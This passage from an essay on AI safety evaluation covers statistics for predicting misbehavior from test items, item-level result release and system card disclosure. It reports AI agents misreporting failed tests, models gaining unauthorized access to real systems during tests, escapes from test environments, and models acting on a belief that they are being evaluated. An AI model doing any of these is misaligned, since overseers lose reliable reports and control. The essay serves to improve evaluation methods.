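With 81 independent models, an evaluator would have a good chance of finding one very strong item. But most items that predicted outcomes in the personality studies did so weakly, and finding weak predictors takes many more models.

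With 24 models, choosing the item in advance helps an evaluator more than any other step. A single item chosen beforehand needs a correlation of only 0.40 to be significant, and an item with a true correlation of 0.54 reaches that threshold about 80% of the time. If the evaluator chooses ten items beforehand, the threshold rises to 0.55, and an item with the same true correlation reaches it about half the time.

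Real items overlap, so 877 of them amount to fewer than 877 independent tries. Even if they amounted to only 88, the largest chance correlation would still typically be 0.53. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a developer privately tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score. In its scenarios, 27 overlapping versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests overlap, but it is stricter than necessary.

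An evaluator can allow for the overlap by shuffling the outcomes among the models thousands of times and recording the largest correlation each time. A real correlation should be larger than 95% of these recorded values. But shuffling treats the models as interchangeable, which they are not if some are closely related.

### Results that changed when researchers added models

Correlations across so few models are unstable, as Wang and colleagues found in their audit of agent benchmarks. Across seven models, two benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, an apparent trade-off that vanished when they tested 18. The first result was not unusual for so small a sample. When they drew random groups of seven from the same 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Even when they started with all 18, removing one developer's models gave estimates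 from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

Other correlations in the audit also changed with the set of models. Recognizing harmless records on R-Judge correlated 0.85 with one test of academic knowledge in the first nine models, but 0.16 in 20. After adjustment for knowledge, the correlation between recognizing harmless records and avoiding blackmail and leaking fell from +0.41 in 18 models to +0.23 in all 25 eligible models. Knowledge itself correlated −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaking in the original 21 models, but +0.07 in 19 models added later.

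These comparisons used whole benchmark scores and a handful of predictors. Wang and colleagues estimate that with about 19 models, a true correlation must be about 0.62 for a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In Contreras's questionnaire study, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated verbosity across 25 models was 0.40, with a similarly wide 95% interval of −0.18 to +0.70. A search through hundreds of items with samples this small faces the same uncertainty for every item.

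Selecting the items that do best in a small sample also exaggerates how good they are. With 24 models, an item passes the Bonferroni correction only if its sample correlation is at least 0.73, so an item with a true correlation of 0.54 can pass only if the sample overstates that correlation by at least 0.19. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar effect on one benchmark. The items that seemed to separate models best in one half of their sample kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half, or 68% after a statistical correction.

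### Related models count for less

The calculation assumed 24 independent models. Real models share developers, training data and often a base model, which developers adapt into several products. If four versions of one model all refuse a prompt and rarely misbehave, they may be closer to one piece of evidence than four that refusing it predicts good behavior.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was also about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for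 two with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An evaluator may therefore include near-duplicate models in a sample without knowing it.

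Other studies found similar patterns. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether claims were true from the internal activity of 15 open models. The classifiers' errors correlated 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. *TokenPrint* (2026) measured similarity on a different scale and found 0.33 between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.28 within a lineage and 0.17 between unrelated models. *PhyloLM* (2024) used only model outputs to reconstruct the family tree of five models descended from the same Mistral line.

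Similarity that every model shares does not distort a comparison between them, because it raises or lowers all of their results together. The extra similarity among relatives does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information is left when models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families labeled how pairs of sentences relate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling then gives the number of independent votes:

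9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.2

This formula is for averages and so applies to votes. A correlation between an item and an outcome suffers only if relatives resemble each other in both. Let *m* be the number of models per family, ρ₁ the share of the item's variance that lies between families rather than within them, and ρ₂ the same share for the outcome. For families of equal size, the number of independent models is then roughly

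*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ₁ · ρ₂)

Wang and colleagues provide a rough idea of ρ₂. After they adjusted for academic knowledge, the developer accounted for about 34% of the differences between models in avoiding blackmail and leaking, and about 57% of the differences in resisting jailbreaks. If both shares are 0.6 and the 24 models come from six developers with four models each, the sample is worth

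24 / (1 + 3 · 0.6 · 0.6) = 11.5

models. With 12 independent models, the largest chance correlation among 877 items is typically 0.83 instead of 0.64. Adding more models from the same developers hardly helps. A hundred models from those six would be worth only about 15.

Items can also predict an outcome because they reflect which company made the model. In the HarmBench response matrix that Stewart and colleagues analyzed, 32 of the 81 models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Among models with similar overall scores, those from the two companies differed by more than chance on 13 of the 398 items. If one company's models also misreported failed tests more often, those items would predict misreporting even if their content had nothing to do with it. The prediction would hold for the two companies' other models until one of the companies changed its training, and it would be useless for a third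 company's models. When Stewart and colleagues scored direct, contextual and copyright requests separately and matched models within each type, only one item still differed by more than chance. They caution that the matching may hide real differences between the companies.

### What fitting more weights costs

The shortage of models also affects rules that combine items. If *k* items have no connection to the outcome, an ordinary regression on them, fitted to *n* models, will still appear to explain *k*/(*n* − 1) of the outcome's variance in those models on average. With 24 models, 12 such items would appear to explain 52%.

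On new models, estimating each weight adds error. If the items are normally distributed and the new models come from the same population, the expected squared error of a fitted rule is the error of the best possible rule multiplied by

(*n* + 1)(*n* − 2) / (*n* · (*n* − *k* − 2))

The table shows this for the 100-item example, where the composite alone could explain 16% of the variance in the outcome, and the composite and item 1 together could explain 32%.

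| Predictors | With perfect weights | Weights from 24 models | Weights from 81 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 16% | 8% | 14% |
| Composite and item 1 | 32% | 22% | 29% |
| Composite, item 1 and nine other items | 32% | −42% | 20% |

A negative figure means the rule predicts worse than guessing the average outcome every time. With 24 models, adding only the right item nearly triples the explained variance, but adding nine other items with it ruins the prediction. The evaluator therefore has to know which item is right before fitting the rule.

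Penalizing large weights reduces this damage. The personality studies use the elastic net, which combines two penalties that researchers also use separately. Ridge penalizes the squared weights, and lasso penalizes their absolute values.

Suppose three standardized items are uncorrelated with one another in the sample. One predicts the outcome and correlates 0.54 with it, while two useless ones correlate 0.64 and 0.30 with it by chance. Without a penalty, these correlations are the items' weights. Ridge multiplies every weight by *n*/(*n* + λ), where *n* is the number of models and λ is the penalty's strength, so if λ equals *n*, the weights become 0.27, 0.32 and 0.15. Lasso subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets it to zero if nothing is left. If it subtracts 0.40, the weights become 0.14, 0.24 and 0. Lasso drops one useless item, but both methods give the other the largest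 weight. A penalty limits how much chance correlations affect a rule, but it doesn't separate them from correlations that reflect real predictive value.

When items overlap, ridge keeps more of what they have in common than of how they differ. In the 100-item example, the direction in which all items rise and fall together has 26 times the variance of any direction in which they differ. With the true correlations, a penalty that kept 91% of the fitted weight on the shared direction would keep only 29% of the fitted weight on the differences between items. Ridge with a strong penalty therefore behaves much like a plain average, which is safe but suppresses the unique part of item 1.

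Equal weights take this caution to its extreme. Like Dawes, the statistician Howard Wainer argued in 1976 that replacing fitted weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly, provided that every predictor points in the right direction. Equal weights can't fit chance patterns because the only thing to estimate is an overall slope. By Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per predictor, fitted weights for 877 items would need about 13,000 to 17,500 models before they could be expected to predict better than equal weights.

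Stewart and colleagues found some evidence of this trade-off in HarmBench. They removed some passes and failures from the response matrix and tested how well different item response models predicted them. They scored the predictions with log-loss, which is lower when a method gives higher probabilities to the actual results. Among the item response models that gave each AI model a single level, the one that used the same discrimination for every item had a log-loss of 0.330, while the one that estimated each item's discrimination had a log-loss of 0.470. These correspond to typical probabilities of 72% and 63% for the actual result.

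However, overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because a version with even more parameters, which also estimated a minimum chance of passing each item, did slightly better than equal discriminations (0.322). Giving each AI model three levels, one each for direct, contextual and copyright requests, helped more, lowering the log-loss to 0.263 with equal discriminations. Estimating the discriminations as well lowered it only to 0.258. An evaluator with 81 models may therefore do better with a few category scores than with hundreds of item weights. But this test measured how well each version predicted further HarmBench answers from the same AI models, not the later behavior of new ones.

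### Fitted rules fail on stronger models

More models would solve the problem of estimating weights only if new models resembled old ones. The best evidence on this comes from research on shortening benchmarks. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a model's score on the full benchmark from its answers to 50 questions. One method just averaged the model's scores on those questions, while the others could also use complete results from other models.

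In the first test, the researchers fitted the methods to a random 75% of the models and tested them on the rest. In the second, they fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
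| Ridge regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Plain average with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Across the benchmarks, ridge regression cut the plain average's error by 37% on average when the new models were similar to those used to fit it. When the new models were stronger, its error was about three times that of the plain average. Even with 200 questions per model, ridge regression was off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. A larger test reduces noise in the new model's answers, but the weights still come from weaker models.

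AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts from the average of the 50 answers. Then it uses other models' results to predict the new model's answers to every question, and adds

(1 − 50/*N*) · (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the 50)

where *N* is the number of questions in the benchmark. If the predictions are all too high by the same amount, the error cancels out. If they are useless, the method falls back roughly on the plain average. Its advantage for stronger models was modest, at about 13%, and shrank to 2% with 200 questions.

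These methods predicted the full benchmark score, not misbehavior. That makes the comparison partly unfair to item weights, because the average of randomly chosen questions is an unbiased estimate of the full score. A composite safety score has no such guaranteed link to how often a model later misreports failed tests, so the composite rule could also fail on a new generation of models. Still, the study shows that item weights can fail on stronger models even when the outcome is made up of the items themselves, and predicting a separate behavior is unlikely to be easier.

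Fitted methods may cope better with models from new developers than with stronger models. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) predicted a model's benchmark score by comparing its answers with those of earlier models, leaving out the model's entire family when fitting. With 16 questions from a set of legal tasks, this method was off by 5.1 points, while the average of the 16 answers was off by 9.6. With 64 mathematics questions, the method was off by 7.0 points and the average by 3.9. A comparison also needs a very simple baseline. On the legal tasks, giving every model the average score of the others, without asking it anything, was off by 9.3 points, slightly better than averaging its 16 answers.

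Short tests can also misorder models with similar scores, a problem that the usual measure of success hides. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how often a short test puts two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They counted a comparison as reliable if the two orders matched at least 80% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge, no method of choosing ten questions could reliably order two models less than 3.5 points apart. With about 250 or more questions, random selection worked about as well as the more elaborate methods.

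Among 32 models of similar size, 51% of pairs differed by 5 points or less, too little for any method to order them reliably with 25 questions. A short test can therefore have a high rank correlation with the full benchmark across a wide range of models and still fail to rank the similar models a buyer is choosing between. A rule for predicting misbehavior could have the same problem. If its accuracy comes from separating a few very safe models from a few very unsafe ones, it won't help anyone choose between two leading coding agents.

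### A fair comparison

A test of whether items add anything to the overall score has to guard against all of these problems. It could run as follows.

1. **Fix the outcome.** The evaluator names one behavior, such as how often a coding agent misreports failed tests, and decides how to count it and over how many jobs. The judge that scores the outcome should differ from the judge that scores the items. Otherwise, a quirk in one judge could make them agree.
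2. **Fix the items.** The list, the scoring and the expected direction of each item go on record with a date before anyone sees the outcomes. If experts think that a few items match the outcome closely, they name them at this point.
3. **Fit the rules.** One uses only the composite, one uses the category scores, and one adds penalized item residuals to the composite. A rule with the composite and the named items is worth including too, since it needs few weights. Two baselines belong alongside them: the average outcome of earlier models, and a general capability score.
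4. **Hold out whole developers.** The evaluator fits every rule without one developer's models, predicts those models, and repeats this for each developer. Then the evaluator fits the rules to models released before a certain date and predicts later ones.
5. **Report the gain with an interval.** The result is the difference in accuracy between each rule and the composite rule on the same held-out models.

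The rule with item residuals has the form

predicted outcome = *a* + *b* · *S* + Σ*w*ⱼ*u*ⱼ

where *S* is the composite and *u*ⱼ is the part of item *j* that the rest of the composite doesn't predict. The evaluator chooses the weights to minimize the squared error plus λ · Σ*w*ⱼ², leaving *b* without a penalty. With a very large λ, all the *w*ⱼ shrink to zero and the rule becomes the composite rule. It departs from the composite only as far as the data justify. A set of residuals can rebuild the composite, which made the residual results in the personality research hard to interpret, but here this gives the items no advantage because the composite is already in both rules.

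The evaluator has to calculate the residuals, choose λ and make every other choice that depends on the data without using the held-out models. The evaluator should also choose λ by leaving out each developer in turn within the fitting data, because random splits favor rules that work by detecting which models are related. Many existing studies split at random. For example, *SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) fitted ridge regression and other methods to between 23 and 63 models and tested them on 6 to 16 others, chosen without regard to developer. It reported almost no error, but in predicting scores on other parts of the same benchmark for models from the same random split.

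Intervals should come from resampling developers, as in Wang and colleagues' audit, although intervals based on only eight or nine developers are still rough. Like this design, the audit also adjusts for capability and checks scores against behavior outside the benchmark. But it compares benchmark scores rather than items, and the researchers call all of its analyses exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

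Confirming a gain takes many held-out models, even after the weights are fixed. Suppose the composite rule has an R² of 0.30 on new models and the item rule has 0.36. If errors are normally distributed and models are independent, an evaluator comparing the two rules' squared errors would need about 350 held-out models for an 80% chance of a significant result. The evaluator would need about 150 for the much larger gain in the 100-item example, from 0.16 to 0.32.

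For a more sensitive check, the evaluator can subtract the composite rule's prediction from the item rule's and correlate the difference with the composite rule's errors on the held-out models. The difference is the correction that the items make, and a positive correlation means that it tends to be in the right direction. This check needs about 90 models to detect the smaller gain and 40 to detect the larger one. It doesn't test whether the corrections are the right size, so an item rule could pass and still predict worse than the composite rule.

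These numbers are achievable if hundreds of models have both item results and measured outcomes. Item results already exist for that many models, but comparable records of what the models did after release are not available at that scale because the developers hold most of them.

### Ways to get more data

Running the same models again reduces noise but doesn't increase the number of models. In a factor analysis with 15 runs of each of 25 models, Contreras therefore weighted each run by 1/15, so that the data counted as 25 cases rather than 375.

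An evaluator can also create new models for controlled experiments. Helm and colleagues list several inexpensive ways to change a model's behavior, including fine-tuning, merging two models, training one model on another's outputs and changing the prompt. An evaluator could train some copies of a model to hide failed tests and others to report them, then see which items the two groups answer differently. The result would show whether an item detects a tendency deliberately trained into that model, but a tendency that develops by accident in ordinary training might appear on different items. A hundred copies of one model would also provide little evidence about models from other developers.

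Training checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of its training, are another possible source of data, and developers already have them. But many behaviors change steadily during training, and any two steady trends correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. If a model gets better at both refusing phishing requests and reporting failed tests over 20 checkpoints, the correlation could be close to 1 even if neither behavior helps predict the other in a new model. Comparing changes from one checkpoint to the next removes much of the shared trend. However, this comparison tests whether an item gives early warning that a particular model is getting worse during training, which would be useful to the developer even if the item couldn't rank finished models from different companies.

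An evaluator can produce many cases from one finished model by changing its system prompt or tools, and then learn whether a test item predicts which situations lead that model to misbehave. But an item could do this well and still be useless for comparing models, if all models misbehave in the same situations.

Capability tests have been run on far more models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzes a response matrix with 5,055 models and 858 questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, or about six models per question. Researchers could use such data to try out the fair comparison between item weights and a composite. They could treat the score on one test as the outcome, use the questions from the others as items, and repeat the analysis with 24, 81, 192 and 1,000 models from different developers. That would give a realistic estimate of how many models are needed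 for item weights to predict better than a composite. Predicting misbehavior could require more models if it depends on rarer or less stable tendencies.

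## Reporting results item by item

A fair comparison on held-out models requires item results from hundreds of models, but evaluators usually publish only averages. If they published item results too, anyone could run the comparison once records of later behavior became available. Buyers and auditors could also see which items a model fails.

### The case for releasing item results

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Another system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet it missed several cancers that all six found. Hospital managers who saw only the averages might replace their radiologists, even though using the system and radiologists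 together could catch more cancers.

Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They want researchers to publish the result for every test case and note the case's features, so that others can group the cases in new ways. To guard against chance findings, they advise choosing the important features beforehand where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

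The April 2026 position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes making such releases the default, in one standard format. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items in six subject areas, including safety. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models, so some have far too few models for fitting item weights.

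Researchers who want safety items can also use the data Desai and colleagues released with their comparison of 56 benchmarks, 39 of which test safety. Petrova and Burden's scenario scores are public too.

The position paper uses bAbI, an old test of simple deduction, to show what averages hide. One item states which animals fear which others, says that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily fears. When the researchers grouped items by which models passed them, the groups matched the items' correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all of those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' scores therefore depended on which animals they tended to name as well as on how well they could deduce.

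The blog post *Show me science* (2026) asks only that evaluators show some of the actual prompts and errors, so that readers can judge whether a test measures anything meaningful. Examples are good for this, but they can't show how common a failure is, because the evaluator picks them.

### One record, field by field

OpenEval's *Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* includes a sample record for one response to an item from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests.

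| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Item | A user asks for answers to a list of questions, receives only one answer, and asks again for all of them |
| Prompt as sent | The same conversation, with no examples added |
| Model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| Settings | No system prompt or tools, randomness set to zero, and a limit on the reply's length |
| Response | The reply, along with text from the model's reasoning |
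| Judge | GPT-4o, with a checklist that includes whether the reply answers every question |
| Score | 0.78 |

The record lists the item separately from the prompt as sent because evaluators often add instructions or examples, which can change the result. It includes the judge because judges can disagree widely about the same reply. Another researcher can use the reply and the checklist to score the reply again without rerunning the model.

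A safety record should identify the model more precisely than this one does. OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o, and the sample doesn't specify which one acted as judge. The version an evaluator tests may also differ from the one customers get. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release almost seven weeks later. Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. A record should therefore also state which safeguards were active.

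### A report that shows the items

Few buyers will read thousands of records, so they need a shorter report. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a coding agent on 400 items, 100 in each of four categories, and runs every item 20 times. It then picks three items that stand out and runs each one another 100 times with each version. This table uses invented numbers to show how often each version failed.

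| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1, new runs | Version 2, new runs | Upper limit for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 items | 7.0% | 5.5% | | | |
| Complying with harmful requests | 3% | 2% | | | |
| Misreporting its work | 8% | 10% | | | |
| Mishandling data | 10% | 6% | | | |
| Refusing harmless requests | 7% | 4% | | | |
| Item: failed test with a deadline in an hour | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 100 | 41 of 100 | 50% |
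| Item: customer records in a log file | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 52 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 42% |
| Item: password in a settings file | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 10% |
| Item: attack on a hospital network | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | | | 14% |

Version 2 has a better composite score than version 1, but it misreports its work slightly more often. Under a tight deadline, it hides a failed test more than twice as often as version 1 did. A buyer who cares about honest reporting would learn this only from the category scores and the results for individual items.

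The developer listed the first three items because they had high failure rates or had changed since version 1. It chose the hospital item before testing because a failure there would be severe. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with version 2's results at 95% confidence, based on the new runs where there are any.

### What 20 clean runs can show

If a model fails an item with probability *p*, the chance of 20 independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

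*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

Version 2 could therefore help attack a hospital network in about one run in seven and still have a 5% chance of passing all 20 runs. For larger numbers of clean runs, this upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and to 1 in 10,000 about 30,000.

This calculation assumes independent runs. If the evaluator sets the model's randomness to zero, 20 runs may produce nearly identical replies, which are little better evidence than one. The limit also applies only to that exact prompt and those settings. A reworded version of the scenario could have a very different failure rate.

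### Comparing two versions on the same items

Some items are hard for both versions. If the developer compares the versions item by item, this shared difficulty cancels out, which makes the comparison more precise.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of failure rates between items, *ρ* the correlation between the two versions' failure rates across items, and *n* the number of items. If *s* is the same for both versions, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

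*s* · √(2 · (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

With 400 items, an *s* of 15 percentage points and a *ρ* of 0.7, the 95% interval for the improvement of 1.5 points runs from 0.4 to 2.6 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would mean setting *ρ* to zero, and the interval would then run from −0.6 to 3.6 points, too wide to rule out that version 2 is worse. An outsider who has only the two averages can't do the paired calculation.

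Suppose the developer had run each item only once, and version 1 had failed 28 items and version 2 had failed 22. If both had failed 20 of the same items, only the eight that version 1 alone failed and the two that version 2 alone failed would help distinguish the versions. If the versions were equally safe, ten such items would split at least this unevenly 11% of the time, so the improvement might be just chance.

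### Why the worst items look worse than they are

A list of the worst items can suggest weaknesses that the model doesn't have, because it favors items that failed often by chance. Suppose all 400 items had the same true failure rate of 5.5%. In 20 runs each, about nine items would fail at least four times, and the worst would typically fail five times, for an apparent rate of 25%.

The password item in the table shows this effect. Version 2 failed it in 6 of the first 20 runs, but in only 5 of the next 100. The best protection is to use the first runs to choose which items to list and then report results from new runs. If the developer lists an item because its failure rate changed between versions, both versions need new runs, since good luck for the old version exaggerates the change as much as bad luck for the new one.

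Statisticians can also adjust extreme results without running the model again, by moving each item's failure rate toward the average:

adjusted rate = (failures + *m* · average rate) / (runs + *m*)

Here *m* is the weight given to the average, measured in runs. It is larger when the items' true rates differ less. If *m* is 20, the adjusted rate for the deadline item is (9 + 1.1)/40, or 25%. The rate in the new runs was 41%, so the adjustment lowered this item's rate too much. Adjusting reduces errors on average across all items, but it can hide the unusually high rate that an evaluator most needs to find.

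*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) used a similar adjustment when comparing results from a language model judge. The one striking effect moved much of the way to the group average, and its interval then included zero.

### Faulty items and mistaken judges

A failure rate that stays similar in new runs may still come from a flawed item. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, distinguish four faults: a wrong answer key, incorrect or inconsistent grading, ambiguous wording, and content the benchmark isn't meant to test.

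Their method is meant to find items that don't agree with the rest. For each pair of items, it fits the never-falling curve that best predicts results on one from results on the other. It then calculates the share of variance that the curve explains, with a plus sign if the two items tend to rise together and a minus sign if they don't. For two pass-or-fail items that agree, this is the square of their correlation. An item's score is the average of these values over all the other items, and human reviewers start with the lowest scores. On three AI benchmarks and two tests taken by people, this ranking was among the best at putting known faulty items first.

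As a simpler check, the OpenEval researchers correlated scores on each item with total scores on all the others. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, the correlation was 0.84 for one item and near or below zero for two others. Some otherwise stronger models were more likely to fail those two items.

On a safety benchmark, both methods would also flag useful items. Hardy and colleagues assume that one ability dominates the results, but safety benchmarks often measure several tendencies. An evaluator should therefore read an item with a low score before deciding whether to delete it.

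Judges make mistakes too, and high overall agreement with people can hide them. Reynolds had a language model grade 54 replies from three models to 18 test items. It agreed with his own labels on 67% to 98% of the replies, depending on the kind of label, but it missed every reply he had marked as a safety risk or a partial success. He then tried three judge models, with and without extra information, and none found more than two of the 11 partial successes. The sample is tiny, and the reference labels are one person's provisional judgments. For four of the six kinds of label, he could not distinguish the judge from one that always gave the same label when he calculated intervals from the 18 items rather than the 54 replies.

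When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures even with an accurate judge, so someone should read the transcripts before treating a striking item as a warning. They can check whether the prompt was clear, whether the reply does what the judge claims, and whether the tools worked as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A pass-or-fail score for completing the challenge would not reveal the error or the damage.

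Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is an example of disclosing single runs. The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity challenge 43 times. In nine runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, affecting real people and organizations. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. Anthropic examines one of the nine transcripts in depth and covers the other eight in a separate section.

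### Objections to release

The most common objection is contamination. Developers might train on published items, either deliberately or by scraping them from the internet with other data. Their models could then pass those items without behaving any better elsewhere. The position paper replies that a public list of items helps developers remove them from training data, and that published responses help outsiders detect contamination.

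This reply is convincing for developers who want clean tests, but less so for others. Keeping some items secret protects the test in both cases. If a model does much better on the public items than on equally difficult secret ones, it has probably learned the public ones. According to the position paper, nobody has yet shown how well such safeguards work in practice.

Hazardous content makes results harder to publish item by item for safety benchmarks than for tests of knowledge. Many harmful prompts are already public, but a model that fails an item about poison may write a usable recipe. An evaluator can publish the score and keep the reply private, but then outsiders can't check the judge's scoring on the items where mistakes matter most.

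Private conversations, such as those in OpenAI's deployment simulation, raise a similar difficulty because the users did not agree to publication. Burnell and colleagues point out that psychology and medicine share data despite considerable privacy problems, but accept that some results can't be released. Evaluators can publish rates for each kind of misbehavior, or use public conversations from sources such as WildChat, which give less accurate forecasts.

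Cost is a weaker objection, because every evaluation already produces the responses. Publishing them requires converting, checking and uploading files, and OpenEval provides software for some common formats. Repeated runs are more expensive. The invented report needs 16,000 runs before any follow-up runs. A developer could avoid most of that expense by running each item a few times and doing additional runs only for the severe or surprising ones.

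Publishing results item by item also makes selective quotation easier. A competitor could publicize one alarming reply out of thousands. Burnell and colleagues report that many researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems. But a developer that keeps its results private can quote them just as selectively, and nobody else can check what it left out. When the full results are public, anyone can see how many runs produced the quoted failure, how the model did on similar items, and whether other models failed the same one.

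### Compromises between secrecy and full release

An evaluator doesn't have to publish everything at once. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can rescore replies, find faulty items and fit prediction rules | Contamination, and harm from hazardous or private text |
| Delayed release | The same, after a fixed period | Buyers and regulators may need the results sooner |
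| Access for auditors | Auditors can read text that is unsafe to publish | The public has to trust the auditors and what the developer gives them |
| Scores without text | Anyone can compare models item by item and test whether items predict an outcome | Outsiders can't check the wording or the judge |

The possible delay suggested in the position paper, one evaluation cycle, could be too long to help buyers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, and the company released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later.

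Auditors get results sooner, but the developer sets the conditions. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, not its tendency to misbehave. It received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic employee, and had access to the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The same conditions applied to Mythos 5.2.

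Outside access can also expose what a developer has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cybersecurity incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Item scores without the items' text would be enough to test whether items improve predictions of misbehavior, provided every evaluator uses the same item labels and scoring. A prediction rule uses only each item's label and result. It would be reasonable to publish the scores immediately, let auditors read the text, and release the harmless part of the text later.

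### What current system cards disclose

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. These already report more than a single average. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with Claude Opus 5 by type of request. In longer conversations, the newer model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

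The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 separates behaviors even further. Its topics include impossible tasks, escapes from restricted test environments, honesty, and publishing harmful content to public software libraries, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Readers can look up the result for the behavior that concerns them.

For at least part of the audit of Mythos 5.2's behavior, however, Anthropic reports a percentage of transcripts for each kind of behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one example. A judge rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internal activity showed that it thought it was being tested and acted on that belief. The rating was at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These percentages alone don't show which scenarios account for the increase.

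cheema complains that the card's wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common this awareness was, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behavior. With results for each transcript, outsiders could compare failure rates in scenarios where the model seemed to suspect a test with those where it didn't. The comparison would still be imperfect, because scenarios that look like tests may differ in other ways too.

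Evaluation Cards, a public website that collects evaluation results, lists undisclosed details next to disclosed ones. The AAIMES Network, an international group that includes government AI institutes, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators give readers enough information to understand and trust a result.

Some scenarios are run too few times for their individual results to be informative, even if developers disclose them. Anthropic ran about 2,300 audit sessions on some 1,150 scenarios for the April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, according to a summary titled *Section 4a*. That is about two runs per scenario, which suits a broad search for problems. But two clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%, so a developer that wants to publish results for particular scenarios has to run them many more times.
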